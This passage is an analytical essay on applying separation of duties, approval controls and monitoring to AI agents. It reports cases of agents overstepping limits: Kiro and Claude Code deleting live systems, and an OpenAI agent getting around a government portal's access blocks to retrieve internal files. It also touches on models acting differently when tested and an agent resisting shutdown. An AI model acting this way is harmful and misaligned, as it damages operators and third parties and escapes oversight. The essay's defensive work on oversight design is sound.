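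The company can also make her silence worth less by ordering only 1,500 castors whenever there is no proof of the price. The buyer's gain then falls to £1,500, and so does the reward she needs, although the company may run short of castors. Tirole later developed this remedy with Jean-Jacques Laffont in their work on regulators and regulated firms.

Without such precautions, the supervisor becomes an advocate for the agent. The finance manager and the buyer will both show the shareholders proof that castors cost £7 this month but withhold any proof that they cost £6, so the shareholders see only the evidence that suits the buyer.

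Cash approved most of Claudius's requests without receiving anything in return. The refunds benefited customers rather than either agent, and customers could argue with Claudius as often as they liked. An argument that persuades the proposer may also persuade an approver running on the same model, so one argument can have the same effect as bribing both.

Tirole's main remedy, a reward, doesn't work against this kind of agreement because it cannot help the approving agent see a flaw that it has overlooked. If the agent notices the flaw but approves out of leniency, a reward might work in principle, but an AI agent has no salary to adjust. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares firms with systems of AI agents and places the agents' incentives in a reward function that somebody specifies in the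 design or at deployment. The nearest equivalent of a bonus for the finance manager is therefore different training or stricter instructions, and whoever chooses them has to know which way the approving agent errs.

Reducing the stakes also helps less against shared mistakes than against collusion. A buyer won't risk his job to bribe someone over £5, so small orders are fairly safe from collusion, but two agents can make the same mistake on an order of any size. A spending limit reduces the damage from each mistake but doesn't make mistakes rarer, and hundreds of small ones can add up. Companies also rotate supervisors to break up corrupt relationships, but replacing one copy of a model with another doesn't help if the problem is a mistake that both copies make.

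In other respects honest agreement is easier to deal with than bribery. A corrupt finance manager destroys evidence and behaves well when she suspects a test. An approving agent that merely shares the purchasing agent's mistakes has no reason to do either, so planted faults or a trial on past orders should reveal those mistakes. When the company finds a mistake, it can correct every copy of the agent at once. The company will still miss any mistake that its testers share.

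### Giving the checker different information

A company can also make an approving agent more independent by giving it different documents than the proposing agent, without replacing the model. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system built on this principle. Its three central agents all ran on Claude 4.5 models but had access to different material.

| Agent | Task | Source documents | Draft |
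|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Writes the draft | Yes | Yes |
| Corroborator | Checks every factual claim against the sources | Yes | Yes |
| Critic | Judges whether the draft is clear, complete and well argued | No | Yes |

A draft goes first to the Corroborator, which returns it to the Composer if any claim lacks support. Otherwise the Critic scores it from 0 to 100 and returns it with comments if the score is below 85. The Corroborator and the Critic therefore screen in series, and a rejected draft can be revised and resubmitted.

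The system hides the sources from the Critic so that the Critic judges the argument as a new reader would. A reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may forgive a draft that fails to present it. The Critic has no tool for retrieving the sources, so it can't look at them even if another agent asks it to. Human organisations usually have to rely on people to respect such barriers. An academic reviewer, for example, can guess who wrote an anonymous paper.

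Waites reported on 474 projects, of which the system completed 327 (69%). The Corroborator checked 733 documents and rejected 381 (52%) for containing at least one unsupported claim. In 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of about 25 points between the first draft and the last. A completed project cost $0.29 on average.

In one case, a user asked for a summary of the themes in a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer invented themes in its first draft, and the Corroborator rejected it. In the second draft, the Composer asked for clarification, and this also failed. The third draft listed what the search results contained and scored 28. In the fourth, the Composer refused to invent themes and offered four alternatives. That draft scored 85, and a similar fifth draft scored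 92.

Waites took this as a sign that the structure had made honesty the best strategy, and described the refusal as uninstructed behaviour. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. The structure may have enforced an instruction that the Composer initially ignored, which would still be useful. Waites also acknowledged that the system's access to writing about institutional design could have influenced the refusal.

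An almost even split between accepted and rejected documents does not establish genuine quality control, as Waites argued it did, because a Corroborator that tossed a coin would produce the same split. Only an independent check of the verdicts could show how many were right. The rise in scores is also weak evidence, because the Critic's own score decided when a project was finished. Even if the scores were random, last drafts would tend to score higher than first ones. The paper does not compare the system with a single agent doing all the work, or with agents that could open the sources but were told to ignore them. Waites called for both comparisons and presented the results as grounds for further research. Users also supervised the projects throughout, and the system drafted the paper about itself under Waites's direction.

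The design still suggests a practical way to improve an approving agent, which is to give it information directly from the source. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a supplier's quote and requests castors at £7 when the quote says £9. An approving agent that sees only the request will find nothing wrong, whatever model it runs on. One that also receives the quote directly from the supplier can compare the two figures. It may well catch the mistake even if it is a copy of the purchasing agent, because comparing two numbers is a different task from extracting one from a long document. The purchasing agent must not be able to choose or edit what the approving agent receives, or it will regain the proposer's advantage.

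Separate information does not help when both agents misinterpret the facts. Cash and Claudius could have received the onion contract through separate channels and still not thought of the Act. A company could give such decisions to a different model or a person with relevant knowledge, or add a legal database and an instruction to search it. Each addition creates another handover that can go wrong, and a central question for Xian and colleagues is whether the gains from several specialised agents outweigh the failures caused by poor coordination. An approving agent that receives too little information will also refuse good proposals because it cannot verify them, and the bed company will then have to pay someone to hear the appeals.

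## Implementation: carrying out only what was ratified

A refusal protects the shareholders only if the party that carries out decisions cannot go ahead without approval. If the bed company's purchasing agent has the password to the bank account, it can pay for the castors even if the finance manager has refused. It might also obtain approval for 2,000 castors and then order 20,000. Accountants, bankers and computer scientists have developed ways to prevent both, but most of their methods assume that the parties are people.

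### Incompatible duties

Accountants call two duties incompatible if a person with both could make a mistake or commit fraud and then hide it in the course of their normal work. Suppose a clerk at the bed company handles incoming payments and can also write off debts that customers are unlikely to pay. When a hospital pays £500, she can keep the money and write off the hospital's debt. Nobody then sends the hospital a reminder, so nobody discovers the theft. If she could not write off debts, the hospital would get a reminder and complain that it had already paid.

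Accountants commonly divide duties into authorisation, custody of assets, record-keeping and reconciliation, which means comparing the records with one another and with what the company has. Ideally, nobody holds more than one of these duties. Authorisation is close to ratification, and reconciliation is part of monitoring. Custody and record-keeping both belong to implementation, but accountants separate them because whoever monitors a payment relies on the record of it. An executor who both moves the money and writes the record can use the record to hide what happened to the money. Nick Leeson had both powers at Barings, and the losses he hid ruined the bank in 1995.

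A small company that doesn't have enough staff to separate these duties can use compensating controls instead, such as having the owner read the bank statements every month. The same control also works for a purchasing agent that both pays suppliers and keeps the accounts. If the bank sends its statements straight to the accountant, the agent cannot alter them before she checks them.

### Building the rule into the software

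Banks use a version of the rule called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and the bank's system holds it until another employee, the checker, releases it. The system prevents the maker from carrying out a payment that has not been ratified, whereas the maker could ignore a paper form that required two signatures.

In 1987, David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, turned such practices into a general model for computer systems. They argued that military security policies, which concentrate on keeping secrets, were a poor fit for businesses because businesses mostly need to keep their records correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records that their paper led to the workshop that October.

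In the Clark–Wilson model, users never change important data directly. They can only run programs that somebody has certified as leaving the data in a valid state. A program that pays a supplier, for example, must reduce the bank balance and the company's debt by the same amount. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations:

(user, program, data)

The bed company's list might let the buyer run the ordering program on the order book and the finance manager run the release program on supplier payments. The list has to preserve the separation of duties. Each program also logs enough for somebody to reconstruct what it did.

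Clark and Wilson added that anyone who certifies a program, and so decides who may use it, must not be able to run it. This rule is especially useful for AI agents, because a purchasing agent without permission to release payments could give itself that permission if it could edit the list of who may run each program.

### Static and dynamic separation

A company can apply the separation of duties to people's permissions or to how they use those permissions. Under static separation, nobody may hold both roles. Under dynamic separation, one person may hold both but may not use both on the same transaction.

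Suppose the bed company's buyer is on holiday and the finance manager has to order castors herself. A static rule forbids this unless the company first takes away her right to approve purchases. A dynamic rule lets her make the request as long as somebody else, such as the managing director, approves it. A dynamic rule is more convenient for a company with few staff, but the system has to record who did what.

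Many companies manage permissions through roles, so an employee with the role of "buyer" receives every permission attached to it. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr showed that the standard form of this scheme cannot express a rule against one user acting twice on the same transaction, and proposed adding a history of what users have done. Some systems only prevent a user from having the requester and approver roles active in the same session. The finance manager could request the castors, log out, log in again as an approver and approve her own request. A supplier that advertises "separation of duties" may be selling any of these schemes. Simon (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found no single accepted meaning of the term.

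The static rule has a precise form. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, stated it in terms of the permissions that a sensitive task requires. For a chosen number k:

no group of fewer than k people together holds every permission the task needs

A castor purchase needs permission to request, approve, order and pay. If the buyer can request and order, the finance manager can approve, and a clerk can pay, a purchase takes three people and the rule holds for k = 3. If the finance manager also receives permission to pay while the clerk is away, she and the buyer can complete a purchase together, and the rule holds only for k = 2.

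The dynamic version counts the people who acted on one transaction:

number of distinct people who took part ≥ k

In *Beyond Separation of Duty*, Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2005) described the requirement generally, as a team of at least k users, without specifying who performs which step. This makes it easy to apply to any task, but a minimum number of users doesn't by itself protect ratification. If the buyer requests, approves and orders the castors and the clerk then pays, two people have taken part, yet the buyer has approved her own request. The company must also require that the approver and the requester be different people.

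### Two accounts and one decider

A computer system cannot count the people behind its accounts. Two accounts are evidence of two people only if each belongs to one person and nobody else uses it. Employees have always weakened this assumption by sharing passwords, and companies respond with fingerprint readers and personal security keys, but AI agents break the assumption even when every login is genuine.

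Suppose one operator at the bed company directs both a purchasing agent and an approving agent, and a £14,000 payment to the castor supplier is due. At 10:02 the purchasing agent logs in and enters the payment. At 10:03 the approving agent logs in under a separate account, checks the payment against its instructions and releases it. The bank's log shows two users with valid credentials. On paper, static separation holds because neither account has permission to do both jobs, and dynamic separation holds because different accounts entered and released this payment.

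But the operator told the purchasing agent to pay this supplier and told the approving agent to release payments to it. If d(a) is whoever ultimately decides what account a does, then:

accounts = |{purchasing, approving}| = 2

deciders = |{d(purchasing), d(approving)}| = |{operator}| = 1

The vertical bars mean the number of different members in the set. The rule with k = 2 requires two deciders, so this payment breaks it. Running the approving agent on a different model might reduce the blind spots it shares with the purchasing agent, but the operator could still instruct them both.

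To restore the separation, the company has to put someone other than the operator in charge of the approving agent's instructions, credentials and permissions, and prevent the operator from changing them. This extends Clark and Wilson's rule about certifiers from programs to agents. The company should also check what its system administrators can access, because an administrator who can reset both agents' credentials can complete the payment alone, even if she has never handled a purchase.

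The opposite mismatch occurs when an employee lets an AI agent work through her account. The log then contains only her name, although she chose the task and the agent chose how to carry it out. A dispute over a cloud outage was largely about this arrangement.

### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use this service to see and manage what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported on 19 February 2026 that an AI tool had caused the interruption, and Amazon disputed this the next day.

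The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes to a system. Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This account comes from four people familiar with the matter who spoke to a newspaper. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as those people. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally require it.

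Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It had told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A brief interruption of one service in one of 39 regions |
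| Cause | Engineers let Kiro act with their permissions and no second approval | A misconfigured role |
| Part played by AI | Kiro chose to delete the environment | A coincidence |
| Other incidents | A second one, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |
| Remedy | Mandatory peer review and staff training | Mandatory peer review for production access, among other safeguards |

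The disagreement over a second event may be narrower than it looks. Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report* quotes Amazon's earlier comment to the newspaper that "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error". Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Something may therefore have gone wrong twice, with only one of the incidents affecting AWS customers.

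In both accounts, Cost Explorer failed in December while an engineer was using an AI tool, and the engineer's permissions were broad enough to cause the failure. The accounts also agree that Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, only after the failure. Amazon's reply did not dispute that the engineer had acted without a second approval. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that the reply also neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

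These points are enough to show that separation failed. Whether the mistake was the engineer's or Kiro's, one account could carry out a damaging change that nobody else had ratified. Kiro's default request for authorisation would not have fixed this, because it goes to the person using the tool. The engineer might have stopped the change if she had read the request, but she would still have been approving work done on her own behalf with her own permissions.

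Amazon's claim that a person could have caused the same interruption by hand is plausible, and it strengthens the case for a second approval. Its description of the AI tool's involvement as a "coincidence" is harder to accept. Excessive permissions are more dangerous when an agent has them, because an engineer who asks it to fix a problem may not realise that it could delete a live system, whereas one who types the delete command has chosen to do so. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no comparison. It also had an interest in the answer, since it sells Kiro to customers and, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, had set a goal of 80% weekly use among its own staff.

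The question arose again in March, after outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

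Nolan's main case is simpler because the person responsible, an engineer named Alexey Grigorev, described it himself. He was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent treated the live site as safe to delete and erased a database containing years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He concluded that he had removed the safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes. He was risking only his own work, but a second person might still have noticed the mistake.

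*How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of autonomous agents at Amazon wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Writing code is implementation, and a company can hand all of it to agents while people still decide what to release.

The new peer review closes part of the gap that the December interruption exposed by requiring a colleague to agree before an engineer gets access to production. But approving access is different from approving an action. A colleague might approve an hour's access to repair a billing page, and the engineer's agent might use that hour to delete the system behind it. It is unclear from Amazon's short description whether reviewers also approve the specific changes.

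### Tying an approval to its content

An approval controls implementation only if it applies to the exact details of the action. If the finance manager approves "the payment to the castor supplier", and the purchasing agent then changes the amount from £14,000 to £19,000 or copies the bank details from a forged invoice, the bank will make a payment whose amount or destination she did not approve.

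The European Union's payment rules address this with a requirement called dynamic linking, which took effect in September 2019. It covers most online payments, but there are exemptions, including for some small payments. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. In the example, the finance manager would see £14,000 and the supplier's name on her phone and confirm them. The resulting code would not work for a payment of £19,000 or for a payee other than the supplier.

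The protection covers only the details in the code. When a payer approves a batch of payments, the rule ties the code to the total and to the list of payees. If the bed company pays 30 suppliers a total of £90,000 in one batch, the code need not fix how much each supplier receives. The code also does not cover what the company is buying, so the agent could order worse castors for the same £14,000. Dynamic linking does not require a second person either. A buyer who enters a payment and confirms it on her own phone satisfies the rule, so the company still needs a separate checker.

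Software can extend the same idea to a whole document with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the document's exact contents. Changing a single digit of the order produces a different fingerprint. The system stores the fingerprint of the order the finance manager approved and, just before an order goes out, compares that order's fingerprint with the stored one. If they differ, the order goes back to her. The approval should also work only once, or the agent could use it to pay the same £14,000 twice.

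The check has to sit outside the AI agent. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that an approval gate outside the model worked far better than instructing the model to seek approval, though the two tests used different samples and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) set out a design in which different components propose an action, decide on it, issue the authorisation and enforce it. The design is theoretical, and Goujon reported no measurements. He stated that its guarantee holds only if every route by which an agent can act has a working checkpoint, nobody has compromised the keys, and the action carried out is identical to the one the system verified.

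Each of these assumptions can easily fail at the bed company. The purchasing agent may have to pass a checkpoint for bank transfers but also have a company credit card number. It may be able to read the file containing the finance manager's signing key. Or the system may verify a summary of the order, while the full version sent to the supplier has a different quantity.

Like the order itself, the documents an agent relies on can change. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company had already replaced, because the old policy was still in its files. The system described in the paper attaches approval to one fingerprinted version of each document and lets agents use only approved, current versions. In a test with 30 questions, it produced acceptable answers 97% of the time,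 against 90–93% for ordinary keyword search. That is a difference of only one or two answers, so the case for the design depends more on its logic than on this result. The system would be useful wherever a finance manager approves a rule in advance, because without it neither she nor an auditor could be sure which version the agent had followed.

### Signed mandates for purchases by AI agents

Payment companies have begun to apply these ideas to shopping by AI agents. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, and Mastercard has a framework called Agent Pay. The original version of Google's protocol centres on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A cart mandate lists exact items at an exact price, and the user signs it at checkout. An intent mandate covers purchases the agent will make while the user is away. The user signs it beforehand,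 with conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent completes the purchase when it finds an offer that meets them.

| | Dynamic linking | Cart mandate | Intent mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person approves | At payment | At checkout | Before the agent starts looking |
| What the approval fixes | Amount and payee | Items and price | Limits on what the agent may buy |
| What the agent can still choose | What the money buys | Very little | Any offer within the limits |

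A cart mandate is the closest to ratification, because it covers one purchase, including the goods, which dynamic linking does not cover. An intent mandate is more like the purchasing rules a finance manager approves in advance, and has the same weakness. If her limit is £8 per castor, the agent may pay £8 even when another supplier charges £7, and the signature proves only that the purchase stayed within the limit. She can tighten the limits, but then she risks that no offer will meet them and the assembly line will stop.

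Both kinds of mandate make it easier to establish later who authorised what. If the agent buys 20,000 castors, the supplier cannot use a mandate for 2,000 as proof of consent. But a digital signature identifies a key, and keys have the same problem as accounts. If the operator who instructs the purchasing agent also holds the signing key, she can draft the purchase, sign the mandate and have the agent carry it out, all with valid signatures. For the mandate to count as a second person's approval, the finance manager has to keep the key on a device that neither the operator nor the agent can use.

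## Monitoring: measuring performance and applying consequences

A signed mandate protects the bed company only if somebody later compares it with what the purchasing agent bought and acts on any difference. Monitoring includes both tasks. AI agents are easier to measure than people in some respects, because software can record everything they do, but most of the rewards and penalties companies use have no effect on them.

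### Rewards and penalties without a career

A human buyer turns down a bribe partly because she hopes for a promotion. Fama and Jensen relied on such career motives, but an AI agent lacks them, so the company needs substitutes that work whatever the agent values.

| What motivates the buyer | Why it fails with the purchasing agent | What the company can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The agent owns nothing and has no use for a bonus | Rewrite its instructions, or have the developer retrain it |
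| Promotion | It has no career | Widen or withdraw its permissions as its record improves or worsens |
| Reputation | It does not look for other jobs, though its developer looks for other customers | Report its faults to the developer and to other users |
| Dismissal | It loses no income | Replace it with another model or a person |

A penalty limits the damage a person can do and gives her a reason to behave better. If the company threatens to cut the buyer's spending limit from £20,000 to £1,000, she may become more careful before the company has to cut it. The same threat does not make the AI purchasing agent more careful. The company therefore has to start the agent on a spending limit no higher than it can afford to lose, and raise the limit as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates.

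Retraining can change how the agent behaves. Developers often train a model by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers call the score a reward, but the agent does not earn and keep it the way the buyer does her bonus. Retraining can also introduce new faults, so the company has to test the agent again.

A person who responds to pay must still be accountable for the agent. The bed company could reduce the finance manager's bonus when the agent she deployed orders badly, and negotiate a contract under which the developer refunds part of the loss. But a manager who loses money for every fault discovered may prefer not to look for them. The company can penalise her less for faults she reports than for faults the accountant finds, provided the accountant can find them without relying on her.

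### Kolt's case against the usual remedies

The legal scholar Kolt (2025) argued in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of governing agents (incentives before the agent starts work, monitoring while it works, and enforcement afterwards) all fit AI badly.

Incentives fail partly because an AI agent need not care about money. Programmers could make it value its own resources, but it would then have a conflict of interest with the company, which is the problem that agency law tries to solve. Incentives also address motivation, but AI agents often fail because they lack competence. A bonus would not help a customer service agent that misstates the company's policy because it has never met such a case before.

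Monitoring becomes expensive when agents work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow. Some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge at all. Companies also adopt these systems to improve on human performance, which limits how well people can judge the results. Other AI agents could do the checking, but Kolt pointed out that they carry the same risks as the agents they check, and that a failure would do more damage once people trusted them.

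Enforcement usually means ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties or damaging the offender's reputation. A company may find it costly to switch off an AI agent that its operations depend on, and a capable agent might resist. Fines and prison do not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom. If developers made an agent value its freedom, they would give it a reason to resist being switched off.

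The argument about pay is hard to fault, but the argument about enforcement goes too far if it is taken to mean that a company is helpless. Withdrawing the purchasing agent's access to the bank works whatever the agent values, provided that it cannot restore the access itself. It also takes seconds, while dismissing an employee may take months. Reputation still matters for the companies that produce AI systems, and Kolt cited research arguing that they may be highly sensitive to it. The company using the agent mainly loses deterrence, because penalising the agent for one bad order does not make it avoid the next one unless somebody changes the agent or its permissions.

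Kolt also described ways AI agents are easier to observe than people. They can produce detailed records automatically. Developers can read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, although this text may not reflect what produced the action. Researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with employees. For example, one team built deceptive agents to test whether technical safeguards worked on them.

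AI agents have a considerable advantage over human employees in that tests on them can be repeated. If the purchasing agent pays a forged invoice, the bed company can put a copy of the agent in the same situation and show it the invoice 500 times, changing one detail each time, to find out what led the agent to pay. Tests can also put an upper limit on how often the agent goes wrong. If 3,000 realistic, independent trial orders produce no bad action, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. This wouldn't work with a human buyer, who would notice the testing long before the 3,000th order.

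The result applies only to orders like those in the test, and only if the agent acts at work as it did in the test. Apollo Research tests AI models for covert misbehaviour. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing a finished model. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The company therefore also has to check the agent's ordinary work.

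### How long a bad action can go unread

Suppose, as an illustration with invented figures, that the purchasing agent takes 2,000 actions a day, including quotes, messages, orders and payments. Of these, 0.1% are bad, or two a day. A reviewer reads a random 2% of all actions, or 40 a day, and recognises every bad one she reads. Then:

average days until she reads a bad action = 1 ÷ (actions per day × share bad × share read) = 1 ÷ (2,000 × 0.001 × 0.02) = 25

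By then the agent has taken 50 bad actions on average. There is about a 36% chance that she will have read no bad actions after 25 days, and a 9% chance after 60. If she recognises only half of the bad actions she reads, the average wait doubles to 50 days.

The average number of bad actions before discovery depends only on the share of them that the reviewer reads and recognises. If that share is 2%, the average is 50, however fast the agent works. Speed still matters because her time is fixed. She could read all 20 actions that a human buyer took in a day and catch the first bad one, but she can read only a small share of a fast agent's actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this problem, "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene", among the ways systems of AI agents fail.

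A complete log does not shorten the wait, but once the reviewer has found one bad action, she can search the log for the other 49. With a human buyer, she would have to rely on paperwork and memory.

An automated check can shorten the wait because it can read everything. Suppose it flags 80% of bad actions and 1% of good ones. It sends the reviewer about 22 actions a day, of which 1.6 are bad, so she usually sees the first bad one within a day. She can spend the rest of her time reading a random sample of 18 actions a day that the check let through. But if the 0.4 bad actions a day that it misses are all of one kind, which it never catches, she will take about nine months on average to find one. An automated check therefore helps a lot with the volume that worried Kolt, but much less with the shared blind spots that make one AI system a poor ratifier of another's proposals.

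### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website, and nobody noticed for weeks. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent was assigned to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions, using published statistics. It found a way into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

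EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts a minister released to parliament, puts it at 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The table uses the Australian dates.

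| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
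| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its records. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so it began looking for other organisations they might have broken into. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. This supports both halves of Kolt's argument. The records made it possible to find a breach that everyone had missed, but there were so many of them that nobody found it for almost two months, until the Hugging Face break-in prompted a search.

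Kolt's argument does not explain the next 29 days. OpenAI knew of the incident by 12 August, and a person could have told the Australian government that afternoon. Instead, OpenAI took another four weeks to write to a general inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Services Australia's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine this failure as well as OpenAI's delay.

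The case is also hard to classify as either poor motivation or poor competence. The agent had nothing to gain from the files, and it was competent enough to break in. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused it access and that it had found a way around the blocks. Neither a bonus nor more skill would have prevented this, but tighter limits on which websites and commands the agent could use might have.

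OpenAI faced the consequences of the incident. The government set up a task force, and OpenAI apologised and promised changes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age reports that the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computer systems. A fine under such a law would affect the people who decide how much freedom to give an experimental agent, and they can respond to a penalty in a way that the agent cannot.

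### Keeping the records out of the agent's hands

OpenAI's account of the breach changed. In the email of 10 September, its security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In the statement of 28 September, quoted by IT-Online, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Further investigation may explain the difference, and OpenAI had offered supporting evidence from the start. But Services Australia had not detected the breach, so it first learned of the damage from the company that had caused it.

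The same problem can arise inside one organisation. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) argues that an agent that reports on its own actions may leave some out, deliberately or not, so its report cannot establish that the record is complete. Brömme therefore proposes that one executive agent run operations and oversee the agents that do the work, while another, responsible for security, risk or AI governance, oversees the agents that capture events, look for missing entries and seal the records. A separate audit function then compares the records with the organisation's rules.

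The evidence function can seal a record by calculating its fingerprint, as a company can for an approved order, and storing the fingerprint with an outside service. Anyone can later check that the record has not changed since. The fingerprint does not establish that the record was true when it was sealed or that no events went unrecorded, which is harder to do.

To look for omissions, Brömme suggested a simple ratio:

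coverage = expected events with a valid record ÷ events expected

Suppose the bed company requires an approval record for every payment. The bank's statement lists 30 payments, and the log contains approval records for 27 of them, so coverage is 90% and the accountant has three payments to investigate. If she had instead counted the payments in the purchasing agent's log, and the log left out those three, she would have calculated 27 ÷ 27 and found nothing wrong. The denominator therefore has to come from a source the agent does not control. Even then, coverage could be 100% despite a purchase on a credit card the accountant did not know about.

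Somebody also has to check the auditor. Brömme recommended that an auditing agent use its own signing keys, receive evidence by a separate route and submit to occasional checks by people who compare its findings with the original records. He left open whether collecting evidence about the audit solves the problem or repeats it one level up. In his model, both executive agents also report to the same AI chief executive, and separating them would achieve little if that agent could rewrite the instructions of both. He left binding decisions and legal responsibility with people. The model is a conceptual proposal that Brömme has not tested, but a small company can approximate its central rule with few resources, using separate keys, an outside audit or an observer with read-only access to the records.

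Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, is a hard case for this rule. The index estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude leads, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models, from the same family, made the ratings. In experiments, models have tended to rate their own writing favourably, so they may also give Claude too much credit for joint work.

A constant bias would distort the level of such an index but not its trend, whereas a change of rater can distort the trend too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Claude leads 20% of the work in both spring and autumn. If the spring rater overstates this by 2 percentage points and a newer autumn rater by 8, the index rises from 22% to 28% although nothing has changed. Anthropic could guard against this by having one fixed model rate both periods, and by asking outsiders to rate a random sample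 of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, because readers can use it to see where the error might arise, but measuring the error would require an independent check.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised broader independent checks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Until recently, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, just before release. Apollo Research objected that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The Medicare breach supports this, because a pre-release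 test would not have covered a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Anthropic has partly kept its promise. It first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

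OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House AI accord it had signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to the fuller arrangement.

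Access does little for the public if the company controls what the evaluators publish. Amodei had said that they should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it does not seek to approve the full text, and that it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts. Both companies have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, but the facts a rival would most like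 to know, such as how a company trained a model, may also be the ones that reveal a danger.

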